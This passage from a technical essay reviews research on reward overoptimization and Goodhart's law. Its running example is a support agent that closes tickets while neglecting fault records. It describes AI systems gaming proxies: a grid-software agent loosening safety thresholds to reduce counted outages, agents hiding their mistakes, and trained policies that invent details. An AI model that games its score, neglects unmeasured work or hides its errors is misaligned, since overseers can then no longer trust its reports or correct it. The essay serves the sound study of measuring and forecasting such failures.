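Gao and colleagues connect these two effects to the coefficients of their formulas. Since the proxy score rose roughly in proportion to $d$, the square root of the KL divergence, they interpret the difference between its slope and $\alpha$ as the amount of regressional Goodhart. Well-behaved noise can't bend the curve down, so they expect that extremal Goodhart causes most of the $\beta$ term. This would explain why $\beta$ fell as the proxy reward models grew, since larger ones may score unfamiliar answers more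 accurately. It would also mean that training in several rounds with new comparisons reduces only the extremal part, because the term this adds to their formula, $\beta d \ln k$, does not involve $\alpha$.

However, this is an interpretation, and the experiment did not isolate the two effects. Isolating them would have required varying the noise while keeping the range of familiar answers fixed, or the reverse. The labels contained no random mistakes, so the proxies' errors came from imperfect learning, and imperfect learning about ordinary answers is hard to distinguish from bad extrapolation.

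The interpretation is especially shaky for reinforcement learning, because changing the unit of KL divergence in that formula changes both coefficients, and the new $\alpha$ depends on the old $\beta$ as well as the old $\alpha$. Suppose $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0.3$ and the proxy rises by 1.2 for each unit of $d$. Noise then seems to account for 17% of the proxy's slope. If the divergence were measured in bits instead of nats, that share would be 12% for the same data. With the best-of-n formula, it would be 17% in both units.

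### Proxies that leave something out

A proxy can also fail because it omits something that matters, as the ticket count omits the fault records. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study this case with a model in which a person values several attributes of the world and a robot optimizes a proxy that depends on only some of them. More of any attribute is better, but all of them use limited resources, and each has a lowest possible value.

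They prove in their first theorem that if the robot's optimization settles, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its lowest possible value. If one were any higher, the robot could lower it a little, use the freed resources on an attribute that the proxy counts, and get a higher score.

They illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. Its designer values ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The best possible state has all four at 5, for a total of 20. Suppose the proxy is the sum of revenue and engagement quality, and no attribute can go below zero. The system ends with about 7.1 on each of these two and zero on the other two, for a total of 14.1. If it started at 2, 4, 6 and 6, a total of 18, the designer is worse off. But if it started at 3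 on all four, a total of 12, optimization helped, even though it wiped out diversity and well-being.

Their second theorem gives two conditions under which optimizing any fixed, incomplete proxy eventually pushes utility below any given level. First, at least one attribute the proxy omits must be able to fall far enough. Second, for every level of utility, the feasible states that reach it must form a compact set. Roughly, this means that moving far enough in any direction leads to states that are either infeasible or below that level. Diminishing returns to each attribute, along with some technical conditions, ensure that the second condition holds.

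The same model can produce the initial rise in true utility. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a small amount of optimization increases true utility if the proxy contains the attributes on which extra resources currently do the most good, and if the robot doesn't waste resources. As the robot shifts more resources to those attributes, their advantage over the others shrinks, and eventually shifting more lowers true utility.

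In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth disputes the conditions of the second theorem. He points out that compactness rules out any utility function with a lower limit, although a proxy can clearly do harm even when there is such a limit. Compactness also doesn't guarantee a loss when the omitted attributes can't fall very far, as in the recommender that started at 3 on everything. Neth proposes a simpler condition, "Actual Balance", which requires that some omitted attribute is currently above its minimum, and that every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the present one. Full optimization of the proxy then leaves the person worse off than at the start.

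This condition suits the support agent better, since the share of usable records can't fall below zero. If the company would prefer today's agent to one that closes as many tickets as possible and never writes a usable record, enough optimization will harm the company. But as Neth notes, these results concern the long run and don't show how fast the harm arrives. A forecaster can use them to predict that the share of usable records will fall, but not how far it will have fallen after a given amount of training.

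### Rare, very large errors

The claim that noise never makes gold reward fall can be false when the noise includes rare, large errors. Suppose that the proxy equals gold reward exactly, except that one answer in 1,000 gets 10 extra points by mistake, whatever its quality. With best-of-100, fewer than 10% of the sets of 100 answers include one with the bonus, and the average gold gain is 2.27. With best-of-1,000, 63% of the sets include at least one, which outscores every answer without the bonus. The gold gain drops to 1.37 while the proxy gain rises from 3.2 to 7.7. The gold gain then falls further before recovering to about 1.5 with best-of-10,000, because the proxy is then choosing the best of about ten answers with the bonus.

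Gold reward recovers here because every mistake is worth the same 10 points. Gold reward may never recover if larger mistakes are always possible and not too rare. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses errors that follow a power law, in which the probability of an error shrinks only as a power of its size. When these errors have a thicker tail than the goal, the proxy and the goal are negatively correlated among the highest-scoring cases.

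Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that keeping a policy close to its starting point does not always prevent true quality from falling behind the score. If the errors in the proxy reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of a large error shrinks more slowly than any exponential, some policies reach an arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no KL divergence from the starting policy and no gain in true quality.

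Suppose that an error exceeds $t$ with probability $1/t^2$, and that a new policy raises this probability to $5/t$. For $t = 100$, the probability rises from 0.01% to 5%, which adds about 10 points to the average proxy reward and requires a KL divergence of 0.26 nats. For $t = 10{,}000$, it rises from one in 100 million to one in 2,000, which again adds about 10 points but requires only 0.005 nats. The same gain therefore takes less divergence when the errors are larger. If the noise were normally distributed, the limit $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$ from the previous section would allow a gain of only 0.1 standard deviations at 0.005 nats.

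If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, the true quality of the best policy grows without limit as developers weaken the KL penalty, provided that quality is also light-tailed and has no upper limit. However, Kwa and colleagues doubt that errors are independent of quality in practice.

Their theorem about heavy tails shows that bad policies exist, but not that training will find them. They also looked for heavy tails in two reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The scores of 16,000 texts written by a chat model were roughly normal, though one test on random text was ambiguous. They then searched for inputs the larger reward model would score unusually highly. A policy that used the best one 1% of the time would gain less than 0.03 points and move more than 13 nats from its starting point, a small gain for so large a change. Light-tailed scores suggest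 that the errors are light-tailed too, but don't prove it.

The support company is less protected because its proxy is a count. If the agent finds a command that closes every ticket from the past month, it could add thousands of closures at once. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents this problem, so the company could cap the number of closures that count each day. Without a cap, a forecaster should not assume that a small KL divergence means a small loss of quality.

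### An agent that optimizes fully

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) models an agent so capable that it knows how its environment works and selects the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. In one example, a coding agent maintains the software of an energy grid, and its proxy reward depends partly on the number of outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when sensor readings cross a safety threshold. The agent therefore loosens the thresholds, which makes outages rarer but increases the risk of a catastrophic blackout.

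In the model, an agent that knows nothing about the environment or the designer's wishes is useless but mostly harmless. An agent that knows the environment well and optimizes a random reward function does far worse, because it makes large changes to the world that don't serve the designer's wishes. Marklund and colleagues call performance catastrophic when it falls below a threshold between the performance of these two agents.

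They then ask how much information about the designer's wishes a proxy must contain to avoid catastrophe. Let $v$ be the threshold, and let $\varepsilon$ be the average result of optimizing the best random reward function plus half its standard deviation. Let $p$ be the highest probability, over all outcomes, that a capable agent could bring about that particular outcome if it tried. Their first theorem says that

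$$\text{information} \ge \frac{1}{p} \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(v \,\|\, \varepsilon)$$

where the divergence is between two coins that land heads with probabilities $v$ and $\varepsilon$. The division by $p$ reflects the need for backup plans. If any given good outcome is probably out of reach, the proxy has to identify many of them.

With $v = 0.5$, $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $p$ equal to one in a million, the divergence is about 4 bits and the minimum is 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which a developer could easily supply. Marklund and colleagues expect the real requirement to be prohibitive because, in their coding example, specifying one outcome might take terabytes and a proper plan might need millions or billions of outcomes. These figures are rough guesses. The theorem also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning about one outcome reveals nothing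 about a similar one. Marklund and colleagues also prove a version in which the agent generalizes perfectly within groups of outcomes but not between them. Reward models are useful because they generalize more widely than that, so the requirement may be much lower in practice.

Their model also allows true quality to improve before it collapses. In a version with a KL penalty, the weight on proxy reward is the optimization pressure. Unless the uninformed policies are all equally good, the agent does better than an uninformed one for some proxy and some amount of pressure, however little information the designer provides. They call this "Goldilocks' Law". The law doesn't specify the best amount of pressure or the shape of the curve around it.

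The agent in this model has no goal except the proxy, and it still causes catastrophes. So severe neglect alone doesn't show that an agent has goals of its own.

### Broken causes and manipulated scores

Causal Goodhart occurs when someone acts on a correlation that doesn't reflect cause and effect. Gao and colleagues again use answer length as their example. Long answers may be better only because informative answers tend to be long. A policy that learns to add words without adding information then raises the proxy score without changing quality. Similarly, a careful diagnosis may help the support agent close a ticket quickly and write a good record. If the agent learns to close tickets without the diagnosis, its records no longer benefit from it. Gao and colleagues expect causal Goodhart to look much like regressional Goodhart in their experiments.

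In adversarial Goodhart, an agent's goals differ from those of whoever set the metric. Manheim and Garrabrant note that such an agent can work through any of the other mechanisms, for example by steering toward cases where the proxy is known to fail. The shape of a curve therefore can't reliably reveal an adversary. Gao and colleagues use the term for a policy that actively manipulates its proxy, and they believed their models were too weak to do so. They warn that their formulas may break down, perhaps suddenly, once models can do this, and they advise caution in extrapolating from the formulas. A later section examines whether current agents can do this.

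### Two predictions for a baseline

Noise and unfamiliar cases leave different traces in the capture index. If the proxy gain is $s$ times $d$ and gold reward follows the best-of-n formula, the index is

$$1 - \frac{\alpha - \beta d}{s} = \left(1 - \frac{\alpha}{s}\right) + \frac{\beta}{s}\, d$$

Under the interpretation Gao and colleagues suggest, the first part of the index comes from noise and stays constant, while the second comes mainly from unfamiliar cases and grows with optimization. With $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0.3$ and $s = 1.2$, the index is 0.46 for best-of-10 and 0.77 for best-of-1,000. If $\beta$ were zero, it would be 0.17 in both cases. The split is approximate because real proxy scores are only roughly proportional to $d$, but a company that measures the index at several levels of optimization can still see whether it is rising.

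If ordinary noise is the only problem, the support company should expect a smaller gain than the number of extra closures implies. Noise alone shouldn't make the records worse, so about 80% should stay usable. A baseline that predicts a fall to 60% requires the assumption that training has taken the agent beyond the cases where closing more tickets went along with good work.

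## From a lower total reward to a neglected task

Even a perfect forecast of the support agent's gold reward would leave the company guessing about its fault records, because very different losses can produce the same fall. Suppose that engineers grade four parts of the work out of 100 and the company averages the grades:

| | Before training | One task abandoned | Equal losses everywhere | Gains hiding losses |
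|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting fixes | 80 | 80 | 60 | 100 |
| Polite replies | 80 | 80 | 60 | 95 |
| Fault records | 80 | 0 | 60 | 25 |
| Refund checks | 80 | 80 | 60 | 20 |
| **Average** | **80** | **60** | **60** | **60** |

If the company had forecast an average of 60, all three trained agents would match the forecast, even though one writes decent records, one writes poor ones and one writes none. The average can also stay the same when an agent neglects a task. If the score for records fell to 20 and everything else rose to 100, the average would still be 80.

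The forecaster therefore needs to predict how pressure on one score affects the effort that each task receives. Economists have studied this problem in human workers for decades.

### How rewards move effort between tasks

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies a worker with several tasks whose employer can measure only some of them. One example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, but critics feared that teachers would neglect what the tests left out, such as encouraging curiosity and creative thinking.

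In the model, the worker adds effort to a task until a little more would cost as much, in time and strain, as it earns. An unmeasured task earns nothing, but people do some work without a reward, so they stop where a little more would start to be unpleasant. Write $t_1$ for effort on the measured task and $t_2$ for effort on the unmeasured one, and let $C_2$ be the cost of a little more $t_2$. The worker keeps $C_2$ at zero. If a reward raises $t_1$, then $t_2$ has to adjust so that

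$$C_{12}\,dt_1 + C_{22}\,dt_2 = 0, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad \frac{dt_2}{dt_1} = -\frac{C_{12}}{C_{22}}$$

Here $C_{12}$ is how much $C_2$ rises with extra effort on the measured task, and $C_{22}$ is how much it rises with extra effort on the unmeasured task. If $C_{12}$ is half of $C_{22}$, each extra hour on tickets takes half an hour away from the records. Economists call such tasks substitutes. If $C_{12}$ is negative, the tasks are complements, and rewarding tickets improves the records too. This could happen because both tasks share the same diagnosis.

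A worker neglects the unmeasured task most when they care only about the total amount of work, not how it is divided. Any reward for the measured task, however small, then leads them to give it all their attention. On a fixed wage, the same worker has no preference between splits and will divide the work as the employer wishes. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this case to explain why home renovation contracts rarely include a bonus for finishing on time. The bonus would reduce courtesy and attention to detail, which the homeowner can't measure.

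Effort can also shift between situations within one task. In *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*, Baker (1992) found that pay based on something other than the employer's real objective generally fails to bring out the best effort, even when the worker doesn't mind risk. In his model, the worker knows more than the employer about when an action will raise the measure. Similarly, the support agent may recognize tickets that it can close without finding the fault. Its records could then get worse for those tickets but stay good for the rest. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that their model covers this case if each kind of situation counts as a separate task.

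Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, draws on Baker's work to explain an often overlooked problem, that a measure can correlate strongly with total quality and still lead to the wrong actions. For instance, tickets closed and overall quality might move together for years because both rise in quiet weeks and fall in busy ones, but training on closures could still pull effort away from the records. This is why Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, describes a measure by its distortion as well as its risk.

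Rewarding a measure can work well when a job has few unmeasured parts. Gibbons mentions a car windshield installation firm whose output rose after it began paying workers per installation. In a survey of research on incentives, Prendergast (1999) reports the matching prediction that employers will avoid performance pay in jobs where workers have a lot of room to shift effort between tasks.

It isn't obvious that any of this applies to software, because human workers bring their own wants to a job, whereas the designer sets an AI system's goal. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) note this difference in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, but argue that the comparison still works because the reward function a designer writes usually differs from what the designer wants, which creates a conflict of interest. An AI agent doesn't get tired, but it has a limited number of steps and limited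 computation. Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan (2026), in *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems*, treat the computation an agent may use on a job as its budget.

### A model of divided effort

Wang and Huang build their model of AI agents on such a budget. The agent's work has several qualities, and the evaluation covers some of them. More effort on a quality always improves it, but with diminishing returns. Each quality has a true weight $w$, which is its value to the principal, and each covered quality also has a reward weight $r$. The agent divides its effort as if it were maximizing the sum of all qualities under these effective weights:

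$$\text{covered: } \lambda r + (1-\lambda)w \qquad\qquad \text{uncovered: } (1-\lambda)w$$

The parameter $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, represents how much the evaluation drives the agent's behaviour, as opposed to the principal's objective, which the agent has partly internalized. Wang and Huang claim only that the agent's behaviour fits this description, not that the agent computes any of it.

Uncovered qualities get less effort than the principal would choose, provided that every quality gets some. The proof is by contradiction. When the agent has divided its effort as well as it can, the last unit of effort is worth the same on every quality, because otherwise the agent would move it. Suppose that an uncovered quality kept at least its ideal amount of effort. Its weight has shrunk by the factor $1-\lambda$, so the last unit spent on it is worth at most $1-\lambda$ times as much as under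 the ideal division. The last unit spent on every other quality must then be worth equally little. Covered qualities have lost less weight than that, or have gained some, so they must receive more than their ideal effort. The other uncovered qualities must receive at least their ideal effort, because their weights shrank by the same factor. The total would then exceed the agent's effort budget, which is impossible.

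The proof gives only the direction of the change. To get amounts, suppose that the support agent has two tasks, tickets and records, with true weights of 1 and 1. The reward weight on tickets is 1, and output on each task is the square root of the effort spent on it. One more unit of effort is then worth the effective weight divided by $2\sqrt{\text{effort}}$. Setting this equal for both tasks makes effort proportional to the square of the effective weight. The weight on tickets is $\lambda + (1-\lambda) = 1$ and the weight on records is $1-\lambda$, so the share of effort that goes to the records is

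$$\frac{(1-\lambda)^2}{1+(1-\lambda)^2}$$

| $\lambda$ | Effort on records | Ticket output | Record output | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | ideal | ideal | ideal |
| 0.1 | 45% | +5% | −5% | −0.1% |
| 0.25 | 36% | +13% | −15% | −1% |
| 0.5 | 20% | +26% | −37% | −5% |
| 0.9 | 1% | +41% | −86% | −23% |

Total output barely falls at first because effort is equally valuable in both tasks at the ideal split, so shifting a little from one to the other hardly changes the total. By the time the total has dropped 5%, output on the records has fallen by more than a third. A company that watched only its gold reward would notice the neglect late.

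The percentages in the table are relative to the principal's ideal split, but neglect is relative to the same agent before training. If the agent already had a $\lambda$ of 0.25 before training on closures and reached 0.5 after it, its record output would fall by 25%, not 37%.

The budget may change as well. Suppose training also made the agent 2.5 times as productive per step. A 20% share of the larger budget is then as much effort as 50% of the old one, so the records would be as good as before. The larger budget doesn't change the split in this example. Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan prove something similar in their own model, where a larger budget increases output but doesn't let the designer obtain any new mix of qualities. Forecasting neglect therefore requires estimating how much more capable the agent has become.

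### Testing the distortion index

Wang and Huang define a quality's distortion index as its effective weight divided by its true weight. They state that, when all qualities respond to effort in the same way, a covered quality gets too much effort if its index is above 1 and too little if below 1. All uncovered qualities share the lowest index, $1-\lambda$.

The two-task example contradicts the rule that an index of 1 separates too much effort from too little. At $\lambda = 0.5$, tickets have an index of exactly 1, so the rule predicts the ideal amount of effort, but their share of effort rises from 50% to 80%. With a reward weight of 0.5 on tickets, their index drops to 0.75 and the rule predicts too little effort, but their share still rises, to 69%.

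The rule fails because the agent's effort depends on how each weight compares with the others. An agent that halved all of its weights would behave exactly as before, although every index would be 0.5. The proof overlooks this because it treats the value of the last unit of effort as fixed. In the example, that value falls from 0.71 at the ideal split to 0.56 at $\lambda = 0.5$. A task gains effort if its index is higher than the ratio of these two values, which is 0.79. With square-root output and equal true weights, this threshold is the root mean square of all the indices:

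$$\sqrt{\frac{1^2 + 0.5^2}{2}} \approx 0.79$$

The ranking still holds after the correction. In this example, a task with a lower index always loses a larger share of its ideal effort, or gains a smaller one. The main theorem also holds, because it relies only on uncovered qualities having the lowest index. A company can therefore use the index to decide which tasks to inspect first. To predict how much effort a task will lose, the company also needs to know the indices of all the other tasks and how each task responds to effort.

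### Do more tools make neglect worse?

Wang and Huang also claim that giving an agent more tools leaves more of its work unevaluated and makes the distortion worse. Each tool adds at least one quality to check, such as whether the agent used it correctly. Pairs of tools add more, for instance whether the agent copied the right error code from a log search into a database query. With $T$ tools, if a fraction $f$ of all pairs interact, the number of qualities is at least

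$$T + f\,\frac{T(T-1)}{2}$$

Every check takes engineering work, so if the evaluation budget grows more slowly than the square of $T$, the share of qualities the evaluation covers shrinks toward zero.

That conclusion holds only if $f$ stays the same as the number of tools grows. Wang and Huang argue that $f$ can't be zero, because combining tools would then be pointless. But $f$ could still shrink. If each tool exchanges data with only five others, however many tools the agent has, the number of qualities is $3.5T$. A budget that grows in proportion to $T$ could then keep up with the number of qualities.

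The argument also assumes that each quality needs its own check. The company could pick up mistakes in many combinations of tools with one check, whether each customer's problem had come back within a week. Wang and Huang reply that a single overall score gives the agent only one dimension of feedback, however sophisticated the evaluator. But the reward in their own model is also a single score, a weighted sum of qualities, and they count every quality in the sum as covered. The agent's effort on a quality depends on whether the score changes when that quality changes.

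Even if coverage shrinks, neglect need not get worse. Wang and Huang base this step on their main theorem, which compares the agent with the ideal but does not show how the loss varies with coverage. The table below extends the two-task example to many qualities. It assumes that half of all pairs of tools interact, that the company covers one quality per tool, and that $\lambda$ is 0.5. The last two columns show how far total output falls below the ideal under two assumptions about the rewards.

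| Tools | Qualities | Covered | Loss if each covered quality has reward weight 1 | Loss if total reward weight equals total true weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 50% | 5.1% | 10.6% |
| 20 | 115 | 17% | 4.8% | 32% |
| 100 | 2,575 | 4% | 1.7% | 63% |

When each covered quality has the same modest reward, the loss shrinks as the agent gets more tools, because the few covered qualities draw little effort away from the others. With 5 tools, an uncovered quality gets 60% less effort than the ideal, but with 100 it gets only 10% less. If the total reward instead stays in proportion to the total value of the work, the loss grows, because a few covered qualities then have very large rewards. Training on a single count, such as tickets closed, may be closer to the second case.

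So the effect of tools needs to be tested experimentally. Wang and Huang suggest giving the same base model different numbers of tools and measuring qualities that the evaluation leaves out. They predict those qualities will get worse as the number of tools grows.

Such an experiment would have to rule out simple confusion. *Proof-of-Use* (2025) reports that the performance of DeepResearcher, a research agent, dropped substantially when the researchers added a tool irrelevant to its task, and that the agent tended to overuse its tools once it had more of them. The extra tools themselves could therefore cause a fall in unscored quality. The experimenters could check this by also measuring the quality of the scored work, and by giving the same tool sets to the model before training. Confusion should lower both kinds of quality and should affect the untrained model too. If training has moved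 effort toward the score, scored quality should stay steady while unscored quality falls.

### What λ leaves open

A forecaster who accepted the model would still need a value for $\lambda$ to predict the decline in the fault records. Wang and Huang give no rule that connects $\lambda$ to KL divergence or any other measure of optimization pressure, and a small difference in its value could change the company's verdict. If the share of usable records is proportional to record output and the agent started from the ideal split, a $\lambda$ of 0.37 predicts a fall from 80% usable records to 60%, and a $\lambda$ of 0.5 predicts a fall to 51%. The company observed 50%, so another cause would have to explain ten percentage points of the decline if $\lambda$ is 0.37, but only one if it is 0.5.

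An estimate of $\lambda$ at light pressure wouldn't be enough to predict its value at heavy pressure. Let $d$ again be the square root of the KL divergence, and suppose that $\lambda$ is 0.25 when $d$ is 1. If $\lambda$ grows in proportion to $d$, it reaches 0.75 at $d = 3$, and record output is 66% below the ideal. If each unit of $d$ instead removes a quarter of the remaining weight on the principal's objective, $\lambda$ is only 0.58 at $d = 3$, and record output is 45% below the ideal.

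Wang and Huang propose estimating $\lambda$ by comparing how the agent behaves with and without evaluation. This shows whether the agent reacts to being evaluated rather than how much training has changed it. Højmark and colleagues distinguish models with narrow habits from models that act on beliefs about their grader. If the support agent skimps on records out of habit, it will do so whether or not anyone is counting closures, and the comparison would put $\lambda$ near zero even though the metric caused all of the neglect. An agent that chases closures only when it believes a grader is counting them would get a high $\lambda$.

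A deeper problem is that $\lambda$ combines causes that the company wants to tell apart. The effective weights include only the reward and the principal's objective, so if the agent has goals of its own, fitting the model to its behaviour will attribute their effects to $\lambda$. Suppose the metric alone would produce a $\lambda$ of 0.25, leaving a weight of 0.75 on the records, and a tendency to hide mistakes lowers that weight by another 0.25. The agent then spends 20% of its effort on records, exactly as if $\lambda$ were 0.5. The model fits perfectly and the deviation is zero, although half of the lost weight came from a hidden goal.

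A good fit does not rule this out. Wang and Huang suggest testing the model with a standard method from economics. It checks whether an agent's choices under different budgets and prices are consistent with maximizing some objective, so an agent that consistently hides its mistakes could pass.

Other models keep incentives and preferences apart. Chaigneau and Sahuguet (2026), in *Misaligned Agents*, study a manager who splits a fixed resource between two activities and has a preferred split. Let $a$ be the share that goes to the first activity, $p$ the share that the manager would choose without incentives, $b_1$ and $b_2$ the rewards for measured performance, and $c$ the strength of the preference. In the average case, the manager maximizes

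$$b_1 a + b_2(1-a) - \frac{c}{2}(a-p)^2$$

Setting the slope to zero gives

$$a = p + \frac{b_1 - b_2}{c}$$

Suppose the support agent spends 80% of its effort on tickets. It may prefer an even split and have moved 30 points because of the metric. Or it may prefer to spend 70% on tickets and have moved only 10. It may even prefer to spend 80% on records and have moved 60 points under a very strong incentive. Chaigneau and Sahuguet find that employers can benefit from hiring a manager of this last kind, who favours whatever the employer measures badly, because the preference offsets the harm from strong incentives. For a baseline, this means that an agent with little neglect may still be under strong pressure from the metric.

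In this model, an employer could separate the two influences by changing the rewards and observing how the split changes, because the manager's preferences stay the same when the pay changes. In a language model, however, training on the reward changes the same parameters that produce any preferences. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) avoids this problem by modelling an AI agent whose bonus for claimed success is separate from a term for how closely the task matches its continuing role. Both are inputs that the system running the agent can adjust, so the bonus is more like a wage than like training.

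The agent's other motives also affect the shape of the neglect curve. In Gibbons's simple version of the multitask model, the bonus is the worker's only motive and the tasks don't compete for attention, so doubling the bonus doubles the effort on every task that counts toward it and leaves the proportions unchanged. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, effort on the unmeasured task collapses suddenly when the worker doesn't care how effort is split between tasks. In Wang and Huang's, it declines gradually when the agent partly shares the principal's aims. None of these shapes is the obvious default for a language model, so the forecaster has to measure the curve.

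### One curve per task

The company needs a separate curve for its fault records, with record quality plotted against optimization pressure, and another for every other unmeasured task that it wants to judge. This is compatible with the formulas of Gao and colleagues. Suppose that total gold reward is the sum of the gains on each task, and that every task follows the best-of-n formula with its own coefficients. The total is then

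$$\sum_i d(\alpha_i - \beta_i d) = d\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i - d\sum_i \beta_i\Big)$$

which has the same form as before. The reinforcement learning formula adds up in the same way.

The total curve isn't enough to recover the curve for each task. A total with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.3$ could come from two identical tasks, each with $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.15$. At $d = 1$, the total gain is 0.7 and the records have gained 0.35. The same total could also come from tickets with $\alpha = 1.5$ and $\beta = 0.3$ and records with $\alpha = -0.5$ and $\beta = 0$. In that case, the records have lost 0.5 at $d = 1$ and have been getting worse since training began. The total gold reward is still well short of its peak at $d = 1$, so neglect can start before the peak.

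A curve measured on one task that the metric omits may not apply to the others. The model of Wang and Huang seems to allow this use, since it gives all uncovered qualities the same index, but they acknowledge that differences in how qualities respond to effort can change the ranking. For example, a polite reply takes almost no effort, while a good record may take many steps. Suppose that both tasks lost 60% of their effort. If record quality grows with the square root of effort, it falls by 37%. If politeness grows with the tenth root, it falls by only 9%.

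Tasks also differ in how much they benefit from measured work. Wang and Huang argue that such spillovers reduce neglect without eliminating it, as long as the connection between the tasks is imperfect. There are exceptions. Suppose half of all effort on tickets also counts as effort on records, because the diagnosis supplies most of what a record needs. With the same square-root outputs and equal true weights, the best split puts all effort into tickets, and the records still benefit from half of it. Training on closures doesn't change the split, so there is no neglect at any value of $\lambda$. But if the agent later learned to skip the diagnosis, the records would decline, and a curve from early in training wouldn't predict that.

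A curve fitted only to this agent's own records would have the same flaw as a fitted $\lambda$. If a tendency to hide mistakes grew during training, the curve would include its effects and the deviation would be close to zero. The baseline has to come from cases where the suspected goal gives the agent no reason to neglect the task. For the support agent, these could be records of faults unrelated to its own earlier changes, as long as they are equally hard to diagnose.

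The company also has to decide what counts as one task. Wang and Huang accept that the number of qualities depends on how the analyst divides up the work, and note that their theorem holds for any division that leaves something uncovered. But the size of a deviation depends on the division. If records list the software version but leave out the cause, they might get half marks overall, which would hide that the part engineers need is missing entirely. Some of the many possible divisions would show a large deviation by chance, so the company should fix its list of tasks before it looks at the results.

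## Which qualities suffer when a score is optimized

Once the support company has fixed its list of unmeasured tasks, it needs to know which are likely to get worse. Wang and Huang's effort model predicts that every unmeasured quality receives too little effort. In experiments from 2026, however, some unmeasured qualities collapsed, some stayed the same and some improved. Much of the difference depended on which behaviours the score happened to reward.

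### Two equally accurate reward models

The capture index comes from an experiment in which Wang, Du and colleagues compared what policies learn from different proxies. They call proxy reward without corresponding gold reward "rent", the economists' word for income gained without creating value.

The experiment used policies with 1 to 2 billion parameters from two model families, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, and proxy reward models from the same families. Each policy was trained against each proxy, giving four combinations with three runs each. The gold reward was the average of two 8-billion-parameter reward models, and it was also used to label the proxies' training comparisons. The Qwen proxy was more accurate when both proxies had the same amount of data, so the researchers reduced its training data until both ranked 79.8% of unseen pairs correctly. Each run lasted 600 steps, with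 a KL penalty of 0.005.

At the end of optimization, the capture index was 0.41 and 0.43 for the Qwen policies and 0.61 and 0.66 for the Llama policies, meaning that 41% to 66% of the proxy gain was not matched by a gain in gold reward. The index depended much more on the policy than on the proxy. The researchers attribute this to the Llama policy's weaker starting point. A forecaster therefore can't predict the index from the proxy alone.

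The index also rose during training, from 0.07 at step 50 to 0.39 at step 600 in one run. Ordinary noise in the proxy would have kept it constant, so noise alone doesn't explain the rise. But gold reward didn't collapse. In that run it peaked at step 370 and then stayed flat, and across the experiment it ended at most 0.10 standard deviations below its peak.

Wang, Du and colleagues attribute this plateau to the KL penalty, but their evidence is weak. Gold reward fell by 0.067 standard deviations in an exploratory run with a looser penalty of 0.001, and by at most 0.007 with penalties of 0.01 and 0.05. A larger fall is expected with a looser penalty, but 0.067 is within the range of the main runs, and each of the tighter penalties had only one run. Coste and colleagues needed a penalty of 0.2 to remove the decline with a single reward model, so a forecaster can't predict a plateau or a fall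 from the size of the penalty alone.

More preference data helped more reliably. With best-of-64, the average capture index fell from 0.42 for proxies trained on 5,000 comparisons to 0.25 for 20,000 and 0.17 for 80,000. These values don't apply to reinforcement learning, even at the same KL divergence. At 4 nats, the Qwen policy with the Llama proxy had an index of 0.28 under best-of-n and −0.14 under reinforcement learning, where gold reward had risen more than proxy reward.

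### What the policies learned from each proxy

To see which qualities had changed, the researchers gave the policies two sets of test questions. The first covered 300 studies, laws, novels and other things that do not exist, so an honest reply would be that they can't be verified. The second contained 300 factual questions, each asked once neutrally and again with hints from the user, including a suggested wrong answer. A separate language model classified the replies.

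| Policy | Correct answer | No answer | Shift toward a suggested wrong answer | Invents details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen before training | 41% | 10% | 57 points | 83% |
| Qwen, trained on Qwen proxy | 35% | 10% | 49 points | 97% |
| Qwen, trained on Llama proxy | 21% | 67% | 52 points | 17% |
| Llama before training | 35% | 21% | 64 points | 95% |
| Llama, trained on Qwen proxy | 30% | 10% | 67 points | 100% |
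| Llama, trained on Llama proxy | 2% | 98% | 60 points | 30% |

Policies trained on the Qwen proxy invented details in 97% to 100% of cases. Policies trained on the Llama proxy left 67% to 98% of the neutral questions unanswered, usually explaining how to look up the answer instead. The two proxies were equally accurate and neither could check facts, but they produced nearly opposite failures, so a developer who knew only a proxy's accuracy could not have predicted which failure to expect.

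These results need to be compared with the rows for the untrained policies. The Llama policy already invented details 95% of the time before training, so the 100% rate after training on the Qwen proxy is an increase of only 5 points, which is how neglect is defined here. Without that baseline, the 100% would look like severe damage from training. Training on the Llama proxy lowered the policy's invention rate by 65 points, a large improvement in something that nobody measured.

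The same caution applies to the unanswered questions. The Qwen policy trained on the Llama proxy gave half as many correct answers as before, mostly because it answered fewer questions. Of those it still answered, it got about 64% right, up from about 46%, though this may be because it kept answering the easier ones.

Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief, hardly changed. The shift toward a suggested wrong answer stayed within 9 points of its starting value in every combination. Gold reward was 0.40 to 1.43 standard deviations lower for sycophantic answers, but both proxies scored them about the same as other answers, so becoming more or less sycophantic would have done little to raise a policy's proxy score. The researchers conjecture that sycophancy would grow under a proxy that rewards agreement.

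This result means that a quality won't necessarily decline just because the score doesn't measure it. To set a baseline, the company also has to ask whether doing the unmeasured task badly tends to raise the score.

### Putting a price on a behaviour

One can measure how much a proxy favours a behaviour by comparing its rewards for outputs with and without that behaviour. Before training, the Qwen proxy scored invented details 0.46 to 0.73 standard deviations above honest uncertainty. Invention increased with training, as this difference suggested it would.
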